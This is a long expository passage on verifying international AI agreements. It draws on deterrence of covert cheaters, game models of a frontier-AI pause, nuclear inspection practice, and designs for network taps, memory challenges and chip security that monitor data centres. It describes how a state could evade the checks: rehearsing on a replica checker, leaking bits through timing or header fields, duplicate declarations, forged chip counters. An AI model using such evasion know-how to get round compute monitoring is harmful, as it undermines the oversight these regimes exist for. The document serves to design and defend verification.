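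Their definition requires that any attempt to cheat has at least a fixed probability ε, called the deterrence factor, of being exposed. The protocol must never accuse an honest party. In their basic example, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation. The other picks one at random to open and check, and then both parties use the remaining copy. A cheater who corrupts one copy has a one in two chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, ε rises to 9/10.

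Under the deterrence condition, a factor of 1/2 deters a party whose loss on exposure is at least as large as its gain, and 9/10 deters one whose loss is only a ninth of its gain. If the party cheats anyway and escapes notice, the definition offers no protection. Aumann and Lindell warn that a party may decide the benefit is worth the risk.

People who design checks on AI have adopted this model for states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains why it makes the defender's job easier. A covert attacker fails the first time anybody notices, so it can't keep trying until something works, as an open attacker can. The defender can therefore combine several imperfect checks, and the attacker has to get past all of them every time. The draft also mentions that a state could weaken this advantage by building a replica of the checking system and practising on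 it in secret until it found an attack it trusted.

### When the prize is a decisive lead

The model fits a company that fears bad publicity better than it fits a state that thinks it could win a contest for world power. A decisive lead in AI would make G very large, and it might also make A too strong for anyone to punish.

Deterrence also depends on when B finds the violation. Let S be the punishment alone. If B finds the violation in time to stop it, A is punished and gains nothing, so R = S. If B finds it too late, A keeps the gain, so R = S − G. The deterrence condition then becomes p ≥ G/S, which no value of p can satisfy if the punishment is smaller than the gain.

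| Punishment | Chance of detection needed if B finds out in time | If B finds out too late |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the gain | 33% | 50% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| Half the gain | 67% | Nothing is enough |
| A tenth of the gain | 91% | Nothing is enough |

Detection can thus make up for weak punishment only if it comes early. This matters for agreements between great powers, which have few ways to punish each other without hurting themselves. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade, because China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Such a threat might raise S, but only if China believed that the United States would bear its share of the cost.

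*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in compliance checks and emphasizes the speed of those checks. Its simple model compares agreements by how much defecting first would raise a party's chance of winning the AI race. Either side could suddenly break an agreement based on verification, but if checks worked in nearly real time, the defector might have only hours to do something decisive before its rival responded. The paper concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, as long as nobody compromised the checks.

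### A pause with a closing window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the timing problem in detail for two countries that agree to pause the development of frontier AI. One leads and the other is six months behind. Each can pause or secretly advance, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
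| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from assuming that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with half the control, which is worth 3. That gives an expected value of 2.7, and subtracting 0.2 leaves 2.5.

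Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0. If monitoring reveals a secret advance in time for the other country to restart its own programme, the country that cheated also gets 1.0. Compared with the 2.5 from a mutual pause, a country gains 0.7 by cheating if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. By the deterrence condition, a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, is enough to deter cheating.

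That figure is surprisingly low, but such a system is not safe. A country that did cheat, perhaps because it valued winning more than the model assumes, would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. For a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret advance within those 12 months, monitoring must have about a 3 per cent chance of exposing it each month. Random checks could easily achieve this if the secret work ran on declared hardware. If that work filled 0.1 per cent of the records, and B recognised every violation it opened, about 32 checks a month would be enough. Work on undeclared hardware would never enter the sample, so most of the money would probably go on looking for it.

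The 12 months shrink because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. After a year, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though its visible position has not changed. Monitoring must become faster to compensate, and at some point it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

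| Version of the example | Last month in which both would accept the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In the last case the follower could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could still start if monitoring cost half as much. If the two rivals were also equal in capability, a secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, so a pause would be possible only if a short lead were not decisive. The pause could last 12.4 months if it took a 12-month lead to be decisive, but it could not start if six months were enough.

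Near-certain detection takes much more monitoring than deterrence. By Gan's formula, cutting a cheat's chance of success to 5 per cent at the start would take almost eight times as much. In the main example, that would cost each country 6.7, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

The other country must also be willing to restart after it catches a cheat. In the main example, its payoff is 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting, so the threat is believable. Gan also tries higher risks, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A very dangerous technology thus makes a pause more valuable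 but can also make the threat to race less believable.

The figures in months depend on the inputs, many of which Gan chose for illustration, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the pause is possible. Some simplifications favour the agreement. For example, the model assumes that every alarm is genuine, and it counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring might expose. Commitments and small samples are meant to limit that exposure. The model also treats any overtaking during the pause as decisive, although in the main example the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

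### Letting chance decide who gives way

Rivals can also use a shared random draw to settle a dispute, with nothing to inspect at all. Suppose A and B agree that they need a neutral facility to examine opened records, but each wants the other to pay for it. If both give way, they split the bill. If only one does, it pays for everything. If neither does, they have no agreement. Possible payoffs, with A's first, are:

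| | B gives way | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A holds out** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this the game of chicken. Splitting the bill is not stable, because either side could then do better by holding out. With fixed choices, the only stable outcomes are the two in which one side pays for everything, and each side prefers the one in which the other pays. It is also an equilibrium for each side to choose at random with equal chances, but then both hold out a quarter of the time and the average payoff is only 2.5.

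A public coin toss does better. A pays if it lands heads and B pays if it lands tails, so each side gets 3 on average. Nobody has to enforce the result. After heads, A expects B to hold out, so A earns 1 by paying and nothing by holding out. A also has no reason to quit the toss if both sides understand that B will hold out if A quits. The coin-flipping protocols described earlier can run this lottery.

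In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann (not the Yonatan Aumann who worked on covert adversaries) showed that private advice can do even better. A trusted mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both sides give way, only A gives way, or only B does. It then tells each side what to do, without revealing what it told the other.

If the mediator tells A to hold out, A knows that B will give way, and gets 5. If it tells A to give way, B is equally likely to give way or hold out. A then gets an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 if it obeys, and the same average, (5 + 0)/2, if it disobeys. Neither side can gain by ignoring its instructions, and each gets 3⅓ on average. Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium. Each side's instructions must be kept secret from the other, because if A knew that B had been told to give way, A would always hold out.

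Rival states may not have a mediator they both trust. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, replace it with a protocol that the two sides run themselves:

1. A writes down the three pairs of instructions, shuffles them, encrypts every instruction separately and sends B the list.
2. B picks a pair at random. It takes A's half of that pair, scrambles the encryption so that A cannot recognise it, and sends it back.
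3. A decrypts this to read its own instruction. It then reveals B's half of every pair, still in the shuffled order, with proof that these match the encrypted list.
4. B reads the instruction in the position it picked.

A does not know which position B picked, and B cannot read A's halves. Cryptographic proofs show that A built the list properly and that B chose from it.

If one side cheats or quits, the other punishes it with the move that leaves it worst off. In chicken, B would hold out, so A could get no more than 1, while following its instructions earns A at least 2.5. Dodis and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the two sides in any two-player game can obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium this way. But in some games the punishment also hurts the side that carries it out, so a rival may not believe the threat. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic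 Protocols* gives a version that avoids such empty threats for some correlated equilibria. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, show that for some games no protocol can do this.

A lottery works only if the loser would rather accept the result than fight over it. That may be true when the lottery decides who pays for a facility, or who opens its first data centre to inspectors. But in Gan's model, a lottery can't decide who pauses if there is no monitoring. Each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so the country chosen to pause would ignore the result.

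## What does nuclear arms control show about random selection?

Governments have relied on surprise and random selection in nuclear inspections for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest system, which checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

### Canisters and calendars

Countries declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its checks around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors rarely measure everything. They usually measure a sample large enough to give a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on how much effort the case deserves.

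Suppose a store holds 200 canisters, each containing a kilogram of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kilograms could empty eight of them. By the exact formula given earlier, inspectors would have to measure six canisters for a 20 per cent chance of finding an empty one, 17 for a 50 per cent chance and 50 for a 90 per cent chance.

The thief could instead take 40 grams from every canister. Any canister the inspectors picked would then be short, but only by 4 per cent, and a quick radiation test might not detect the loss. The IAEA therefore distinguishes the probability of selecting a bad item from the probability of recognising it. It often uses quick tests on many of the sampled items and precise measurements on a few.

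Inspectors also choose when to visit. The standard rules require 24 hours' notice for routine visits to facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) call such inspections "hardly surprising". But the same rules let the IAEA make some routine visits without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* describes visits whose date and time the agency draws at random, and rates inspection plans partly by their chance of detecting misuse within a set number of days.

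The chance that random inspections catch a violation depends heavily on how long the evidence lasts. If inspectors come on ten random days a year and a violation stays visible for 30 days, they have a 58 per cent chance of seeing it. If it stays visible for one day, the chance is 3 per cent.

At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA avoids this problem with "mailbox" declarations. The operator reports its operating data in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random days to compare the reports with the material. The operator has to file each report before knowing whether anyone will check it. The process follows the order of commit, draw, open, although the mailbox doesn't hide the reports from the agency.

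To protect commercial secrets at plants that enrich uranium to 5 per cent or less, the IAEA also limits what inspectors do in the centrifuge halls and how often they visit, but they can still enter at short notice.

### One missile at a time

The United States and Russia inspected each other directly. Under the START I treaty, each could make 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START, which took effect in 2011, reduced the number to 18. Ten were at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were at sites with only non-deployed systems. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considered this equivalent to the old 28, because each of the ten could collect data that had previously taken two inspections.

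The two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. During a visit to a missile base, the inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The host (the arms controllers' name for the prover) therefore had to declare its numbers before it knew which missile the inspectors would pick. The inspectors chose the missile themselves rather than drawing it at random, and they could follow a tip from their intelligence services.

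Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose a country had 400 deployed missiles and had put extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors picked ten of the missiles at random, they would have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only four missiles were overloaded, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. A few extra warheads would matter little between countries that each have more than a thousand, so the inspections could still be useful even if they missed small violations.

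The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011. According to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*, inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, saying that Western support for Ukraine made it impossible to let inspectors into Russian nuclear facilities (Breaking Defense, 2026). Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could inspect the other to check.

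New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The offer would have extended the limits for a year "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump called for a new treaty instead. Later that month, Wolf (2026) reported that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries would keep talking about a successor.

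This collapse happened because every visit needed the host's consent and Russia withdrew it, not because of the method of inspection. An audit of committed records would not have required travel during the pandemic, but Russia could have refused to open its records just as easily.

### Equipment chosen at random

Under New START, inspectors counted warheads on missiles. If a treaty also covered stored warheads, inspectors would need to tell whether the object in a crate is a real warhead, but they would learn how to build one if they looked inside. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, describe the usual answer, an information barrier. An instrument measures the object but shows the inspector only a green or red light.

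The host fears that such an instrument will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give a false pass. One remedy for the second fear is to have the host supply, say, 20 identical instruments. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other 19 home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one instrument, the chance that the inspector uses it is one in 20. If it has rigged them all, the inspector has 19 chances to find out. The 19 instruments have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secrets. The method depends on the inspector being able to recognise the tampering.

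In the inspection procedure described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), the host makes a batch of neutron detectors and measures how sensitive each one is. The inspector then chooses which to use and can take the rest home to check the host's figures. After the test, the inspector picks some of the used detectors for another check. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics, so there are fewer places to hide tampering. In the laboratory, the sensitivity of supposedly identical detectors varied by 3.7 per cent (one standard deviation), so inspectors need correct figures for each detector. If nobody checked the spares, a host could cheat by falsifying those figures.

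### A warhead test that reveals nothing

Glaser and colleagues explain their idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob cannot work out what it was. If Alice had prepared one uneven pair to hide a difference between the bags, Bob would have missed it only one time in ten.

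The full proposal appeared in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It compares each warhead with a reference that both sides accept as genuine, for example one taken from a deployed missile that the inspector chose. In the version that Philippe and colleagues set out, the test runs as follows:

1. The host privately measures how many neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at each point, from various angles.
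2. It gives each detector a head start, or preload, equal to the number of bubbles the warhead will block. It prepares one set of detectors for every item in the test, including the reference.
3. The inspector chooses an angle, and the host brings out the sets for that angle.
4. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which item.
5. Both sides watch as the same number of neutrons strikes each item, and then they count the bubbles.

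Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would show 1,200 bubbles, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500. The host preloads 700, so the total comes to 1,200. The total is the same at every other point, however thick the warhead is there. The inspector therefore sees a flat image with a little random noise. The image reveals nothing about the design, because the inspector could have predicted it without any test.

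A host with a fake warhead would try to adjust the preload. If the fake lets through enough neutrons for 650 bubbles, a preload of 550 would hide the difference. But the host doesn't know which set the inspector will put behind the fake.

| Preload | Total behind the genuine warhead | Total behind the fake |
|---|---|---|
| 700, made for the genuine warhead | 1,200 | 1,350 |
| 550, made for the fake | 1,050 | 1,200 |

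If one item is a reference and the other a fake, the host's best plan is to prepare one set of each kind. Half the time, the inspector's random choice matches the sets to the right items and the host goes undetected. The other half, both totals are wrong. If the host prepares two sets of the same kind, one total is always wrong. The inspector can repeat the test with new sets. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

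Unlike an honest host, a host that cheats also risks revealing its own secrets, because a wrong total shows how the fake differs from a real warhead at that point.

A cheating host is more likely to be caught when more items are tested together. Suppose ten items are tested, including the reference, and the detectors miss a mismatch 10 per cent of the time. The host does best with either one fake or nine. It then has a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection, because the random assignment has a one in ten chance of matching every set to its item, and the detectors may miss the mismatch if it doesn't. Two independent rounds would cut the host's chance to less than 4 per cent.

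Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement on blocks of steel and aluminium under a cover instead of warheads. They used seven detectors and repeated each test ten times, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the pattern matched the reference, the totals varied around that number as expected from chance. The researchers then tried four altered patterns. The test clearly detected three of them, in which they had swapped left and right, added a steel block or removed one. Replacing one steel block with aluminium was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or more repetitions for such cases.

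The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* demonstrates another method, in which the host hides the warhead's signature behind a filter of unknown thickness. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, nobody has yet fully worked out an ideal procedure.

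### A declaration in a sealed envelope

A state may also refuse to say where its weapons are. When the United States asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear sites, North Korea had reason to see the list as a set of bombing targets. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggest that North Korea commit to the full list at the start and open it in stages as negotiations advance.

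Their design lays a grid over the map, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart (up to about two kilometres). This gives 151,200 points (420 × 360). For each point, a Merkle tree holds a commitment either to a description of the site there or to the fact that there is none. North Korea hands over only the tree's root, which would fit on a slip of paper. Each site's entry has layers, so the state can first reveal the type of site and later, before an inspection, how many warheads and how much plutonium are there.

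If American intelligence suspects a site that North Korea has not revealed, the United States names the coordinates and North Korea reveals the declaration's entry for that point. If the site is in the declaration, inspectors can visit it when its turn comes. If not, North Korea has to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. A state can never add a missing site to the declaration later, so it has good reason to list everything at the start.

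The two countries would have to negotiate the order in which sites are opened. The United States would learn more if the sites were picked at random, but North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known. Philippe, Glaser and Felten expect 100 to 200 sites, so only about one point on the grid in a thousand has anything to inspect. Random selection therefore could not simply draw points from the grid. North Korea would also need to commit to a numbered list of sites to draw from.

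*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) adapts the idea for a state that wants to prove its restraint without any agreement. In the paper's example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to load no more than 100. It publishes a salted hash for each of 200 empty silos. Every six months, a value from the University of Chile's randomness beacon picks two of the hashes, and the state reveals the entries behind them. The value then picks one of those two silos for a public demonstration. The state opens that silo's cover long enough for commercial satellites to photograph it, or livestreams the opening.

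One weakness of this scheme is that a state could list the same empty silo twice. Suppose it secretly loaded 150 silos, leaving only 150 empty ones for its list of 200. If it filled the other 50 places with loaded silos, each demonstration would have a one in four chance of exposing it, and ten demonstrations over five years would have a 94 per cent chance. But if it listed 50 of the empty silos twice, every silo it had to open would be empty, and the salts would make the duplicates' hashes look different. Patton and Podvig draw two entries partly to catch such duplicates, but the chance that both name the same silo is only about one in 400. Observers could compare entries from different demonstrations, unless the state replaced the list in between, which the design allows. A zero-knowledge proof that all 200 entries name different silos would rule out duplicates.

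Patton and Podvig's plan to select the silo at random a day ahead may also leave enough time to remove the missile. They say that nobody could do so in a day, but they estimate that taking off the warheads would take only several hours and removing the missile several more. Selecting the silo an hour or two ahead would be safer.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record is more encouraging for declared sites than for secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting arsenals and banning tests. Earlier, weaker systems failed. The IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Better sampling would not have helped, because the secret sites were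 not among those that could be sampled.

AI chips are the part of the problem most like missiles, since inspectors can count them and a large data centre cannot move them overnight. Accounting for each chip's time, as described earlier, resembles nuclear accounting, in which plutonium removed from a store shows up as a shortfall in the records. Model weights are different because someone can copy them and leave the original in place, so checks on weights cannot work by looking for something missing.

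Computing jobs fit the analogy with nuclear arms control least. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and can find particles that reveal what a plant did. A chip normally keeps no trace of a job once other data have overwritten its memory. An inspector also can't tell training from inference by looking at the chips, whereas someone at an open silo can see whether it holds a missile. Inspectors have to sample records made while the job was running, which raises the question of whose recording device both sides would trust.

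The large number of computing jobs in a data centre is an advantage for random checks. New START's inspectors could inspect ten missiles a year, and each inspection required a trip to a military base, whereas a data centre could open thousands of records a day for checking. Unloading a silo is slow, which makes it hard to hide what it holds after it has been selected. A commitment gives a digital record similar protection against changes after selection.

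The threshold for a violation is harder to set for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA can plan around 8 kilograms of plutonium every year, but a limit on computing would have to fall as better methods reduced the amount needed to train the same model. Baker suggests updating the limit for this reason.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. Krawec discusses three in detail and rates a shared database of public information about AI as the most feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rates medium, because companies already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre rates low, because no international body has the power to demand one.

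A random draw of chips needs that inventory. The public database could help find undeclared data centres, but nobody could draw a fair sample from it. Krawec's low rating assumes a central authority, but the United States and Russia never had one. They exchanged lists of their missiles because a treaty between them required it, and two AI powers could exchange lists of chips in the same way. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states can extend later, as the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

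## How can a data centre's activity be recorded for later checks?

When the draw picks job 4,417, A opens a record that A wrote, and the commitment does not show that the record was true to begin with. The chips are little help in checking it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even a high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the host computer, which in A's data centre is A, can reset or forge the chip's counters.

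B therefore needs evidence that was captured while the jobs were running and was not written by A. This evidence could come from network traffic between machines, physical measurements such as power use, the contents of memory, or security features inside the chips. The gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues designed uses network traffic, as does the design in the working draft that builds on it.

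### Where to put the tap

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that it can be hashed. The cables between a data centre and the outside world carry customers' questions, the answers, files and commands. The cables inside carry far more, because the chips that share a large model constantly exchange intermediate results. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside cables would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, and that taps on the inside cables would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, even if they recorded only random samples. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single inside tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so storing all the traffic would be impractical.

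A tap on the outside links does not record what the chips compute, so A could still run a forbidden job. But to get the results out or use the new model, A would have to send data over a link that B taps.

When a data centre is answering customer questions, the monitored area can be as small as a group of a few hundred chips. Monitoring training requires either a larger area, up to the whole cluster, or taps on the links inside the cluster. B could sample these links by switching between optical fibres, so that A never knows which one B is recording.

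### One request, from tap to verdict

When a customer asks one of A's models a question, the question arrives encrypted and A's equipment decrypts it at the entrance. It then passes through the gateway, which rewrites some of the addressing information on each packet (the unit in which networks send data) and hashes the contents. Each hash covers a fixed number of packets, regardless of where messages begin and end. The answer leaves by the same route, often with a single token (a word or part of a word) in each packet.

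The gateway sends B only the hashes, over a separate fibre, and A gets a copy of each one. Both sides store the hashes and record when they arrived. The gateway adds no timestamps, because they could carry hidden messages. A keeps the plaintext and a manifest that lists what each group of hashes covers.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and two questions get answers of 120 and 70 tokens. With one token per packet, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If B later challenges that hash, A has to produce both questions and both answers.

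B receives each hash as the traffic passes, so A has no time to make up a month's log before committing to it. Any number of weeks later, B can challenge a random subset of the hashes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes what would happen next in a sealed evaluation environment inside A's own data centre, possibly no bigger than three racks of servers. B's challenge enters over a one-way link. A supplies the plaintext, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the job. Three separate computers then each do the following:

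1. They hash the plaintext and compare the result with the challenged hashes.
2. They reassemble the packets into questions, answers and files, and check these against the manifest.
3. They re-run the job to see whether it gives the recorded output.
4. They check whether the job was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.

If all three reach the same verdict, both sides receive it. A clean verdict needs to contain only the challenged hashes, while a bad one could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

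The check can also go wrong in three ways. If A's plaintext is missing or does not match the hash, A has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different output, A may have lied about the job or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides have to investigate. If the three computers' results differ, nothing leaves the room and the mismatch has to be investigated.

B can challenge old records again when it has better software, so a cheater would have to hide a violation from later, better checks as well as current ones.

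Keeping the evaluation environment in A's building means that A's data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But if A has 40 data centres, it may need 40 evaluation rooms, each with programmable machines from B that handle A's secrets. Even a few leaked bits could matter. Sharing fewer rooms would mean moving the data securely between buildings. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre of the kind described earlier. The working draft leaves the choice open.

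### Devices that only one side trusts

Neither rival could easily trust a chip that the other had made. The working draft mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change added no parts and was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Harack and colleagues note that fully examining a finished chip of the most advanced kind would destroy it. According to the working draft, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking nuclear warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

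The gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own devices and checks everything the other side's devices send out. According to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, the two sides then need to trust only "physics and basic cryptography".

Recording can rely on an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

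| Part of the gateway | What could go wrong | How the sides check it |
|---|---|---|
| B's hash processor | It handles A's plaintext and could send some of it to B | A receives a copy of the output and recomputes every hash |
| A's re-timer, which re-sends the hashes on a fixed schedule | It could change or drop hashes | B's processor receives a copy of what the re-timer sent and compares |
| The rewriter of packet headers | It could hide messages in fields that may take any value | Both sides know the required values and compare them with copies of the output |

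The re-timer is there because B's processor could send correct hashes and still signal to B through their timing or small variations in the light.

Some fields in a packet's header, which holds its addressing information, can take any value. The gateway can set some of these to zero. Others must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack customers' connections. If one side chose these values, it could use them to send messages, so A and B generate them together by coin flip, using the protocol described earlier. They do this in bulk ahead of time so that no packet has to wait, and the gateway uses the values in strict order.

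The three computers in the evaluation environment follow the same principle. A trusts one, B trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The computers come from different suppliers and run different software. If B's computer added a secret to the verdict, its output would not match the others and would not leave the room. It could still be programmed to produce a mismatch, which would leak one bit to B each time, so the two sides have to agree on how many mismatches are acceptable. The arrangement fails if all three computers have the same flaw.

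Re-running a large model also takes powerful AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vet fully. In the working draft's proposal, a small, simple computer would control these chips and give them the job's inputs but not the output that A claimed, so a rigged chip could not simply repeat that output.

The gateway's hashes have no salt, so B could try to guess what they cover. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapping, B could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and use the resulting table to read A's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or having each hash cover 100 packets, which would make guessing impractical.

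None of this works if A has another way to communicate with its machines, so the designs assume guards or cameras, sensors for radio and sound, and wiring inspections, some of which are random.

### Proofs instead of a sealed room

The working draft's fallback is to replace the evaluation environment with zero-knowledge proofs, so that none of B's devices would handle A's plaintext. Such proofs are slow, and with zkLLM, a proof system for language models, one AI chip needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, or about 108 proofs a day. Even this rate is useful if the requests to be proved are chosen at random. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, ten chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day, and a day without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.28 per cent of requests broke the rules. The draft estimates that a model a hundred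 times larger would need a hundred chips for the same assurance.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion weights and saves work by proving many requests together. It warns that requests sharing a proof also share one random sample, so a batch of 100 does not give B 100 independent chances to catch cheating.

### Timed questions about memory

A tap records data only as it moves, so it would miss a hidden model that sends nothing out. A memory challenge could reveal such a model by testing what the machine is holding in memory. B fills the memory with random data, which A cannot compress, and then asks for the contents of random locations, with a deadline for each answer.

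Suppose A secretly keeps a tenth of the memory for a forbidden job. A tenth of B's data will then not fit, and each question has a one in ten chance of being about a missing piece. By the formula given earlier, 29 questions would expose A 95 per cent of the time. A could store the missing data on another server and fetch them when asked, but the delay would reveal this. According to the working draft, reading a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching data from a neighbouring server takes 1,000 to 2,000.

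Filling the memory also erases whatever was there. Filling it would take tens of minutes for a group of machines, and hours if B also filled their solid-state drives. A hidden model would then have to be reloaded through the tapped link.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) uses timed challenges on small devices. A separate board picks fresh random values for each challenge, so the device cannot predict which memory locations it must read. The verifier compares the response time with earlier measurements and can repeat or lengthen the challenge if the result is unclear.

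Monfared and colleagues ran timed tests on AI chips. One test hashes data that should be in the chip's own memory and takes noticeably longer if the data are elsewhere. Another has the chip multiply large matrices, the main work of AI models, which takes longer if the chip is busy with another job. Other work on the chip did affect the timings, but the researchers call them rough indicators of use rather than proof. Nobody has yet shown that response times measured over a data centre's network can reveal whether data are in one server's memory or its neighbour's. The working draft therefore treats memory challenges as an optional addition to taps.

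### Security features inside the chip

The chips could also do the recording themselves. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would sign a certificate for each job, listing the model, code and data used. The chip would also keep a count of its certificates in protected storage, so B would notice if A deleted one.

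This would give B the most direct view of what the chips did. Outside monitors have to infer it, so their results may be wrong. A second feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Some leading chips already have it, and Harack and colleagues think this could allow a quick start.

Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, and later evidence supports them. They cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Monfared and colleagues point to cheap, practical attacks on Nvidia's version, and note that Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. A cloud customer may be able to accept that risk, but B cannot, because the chips are in A's building and A can tamper with them freely.

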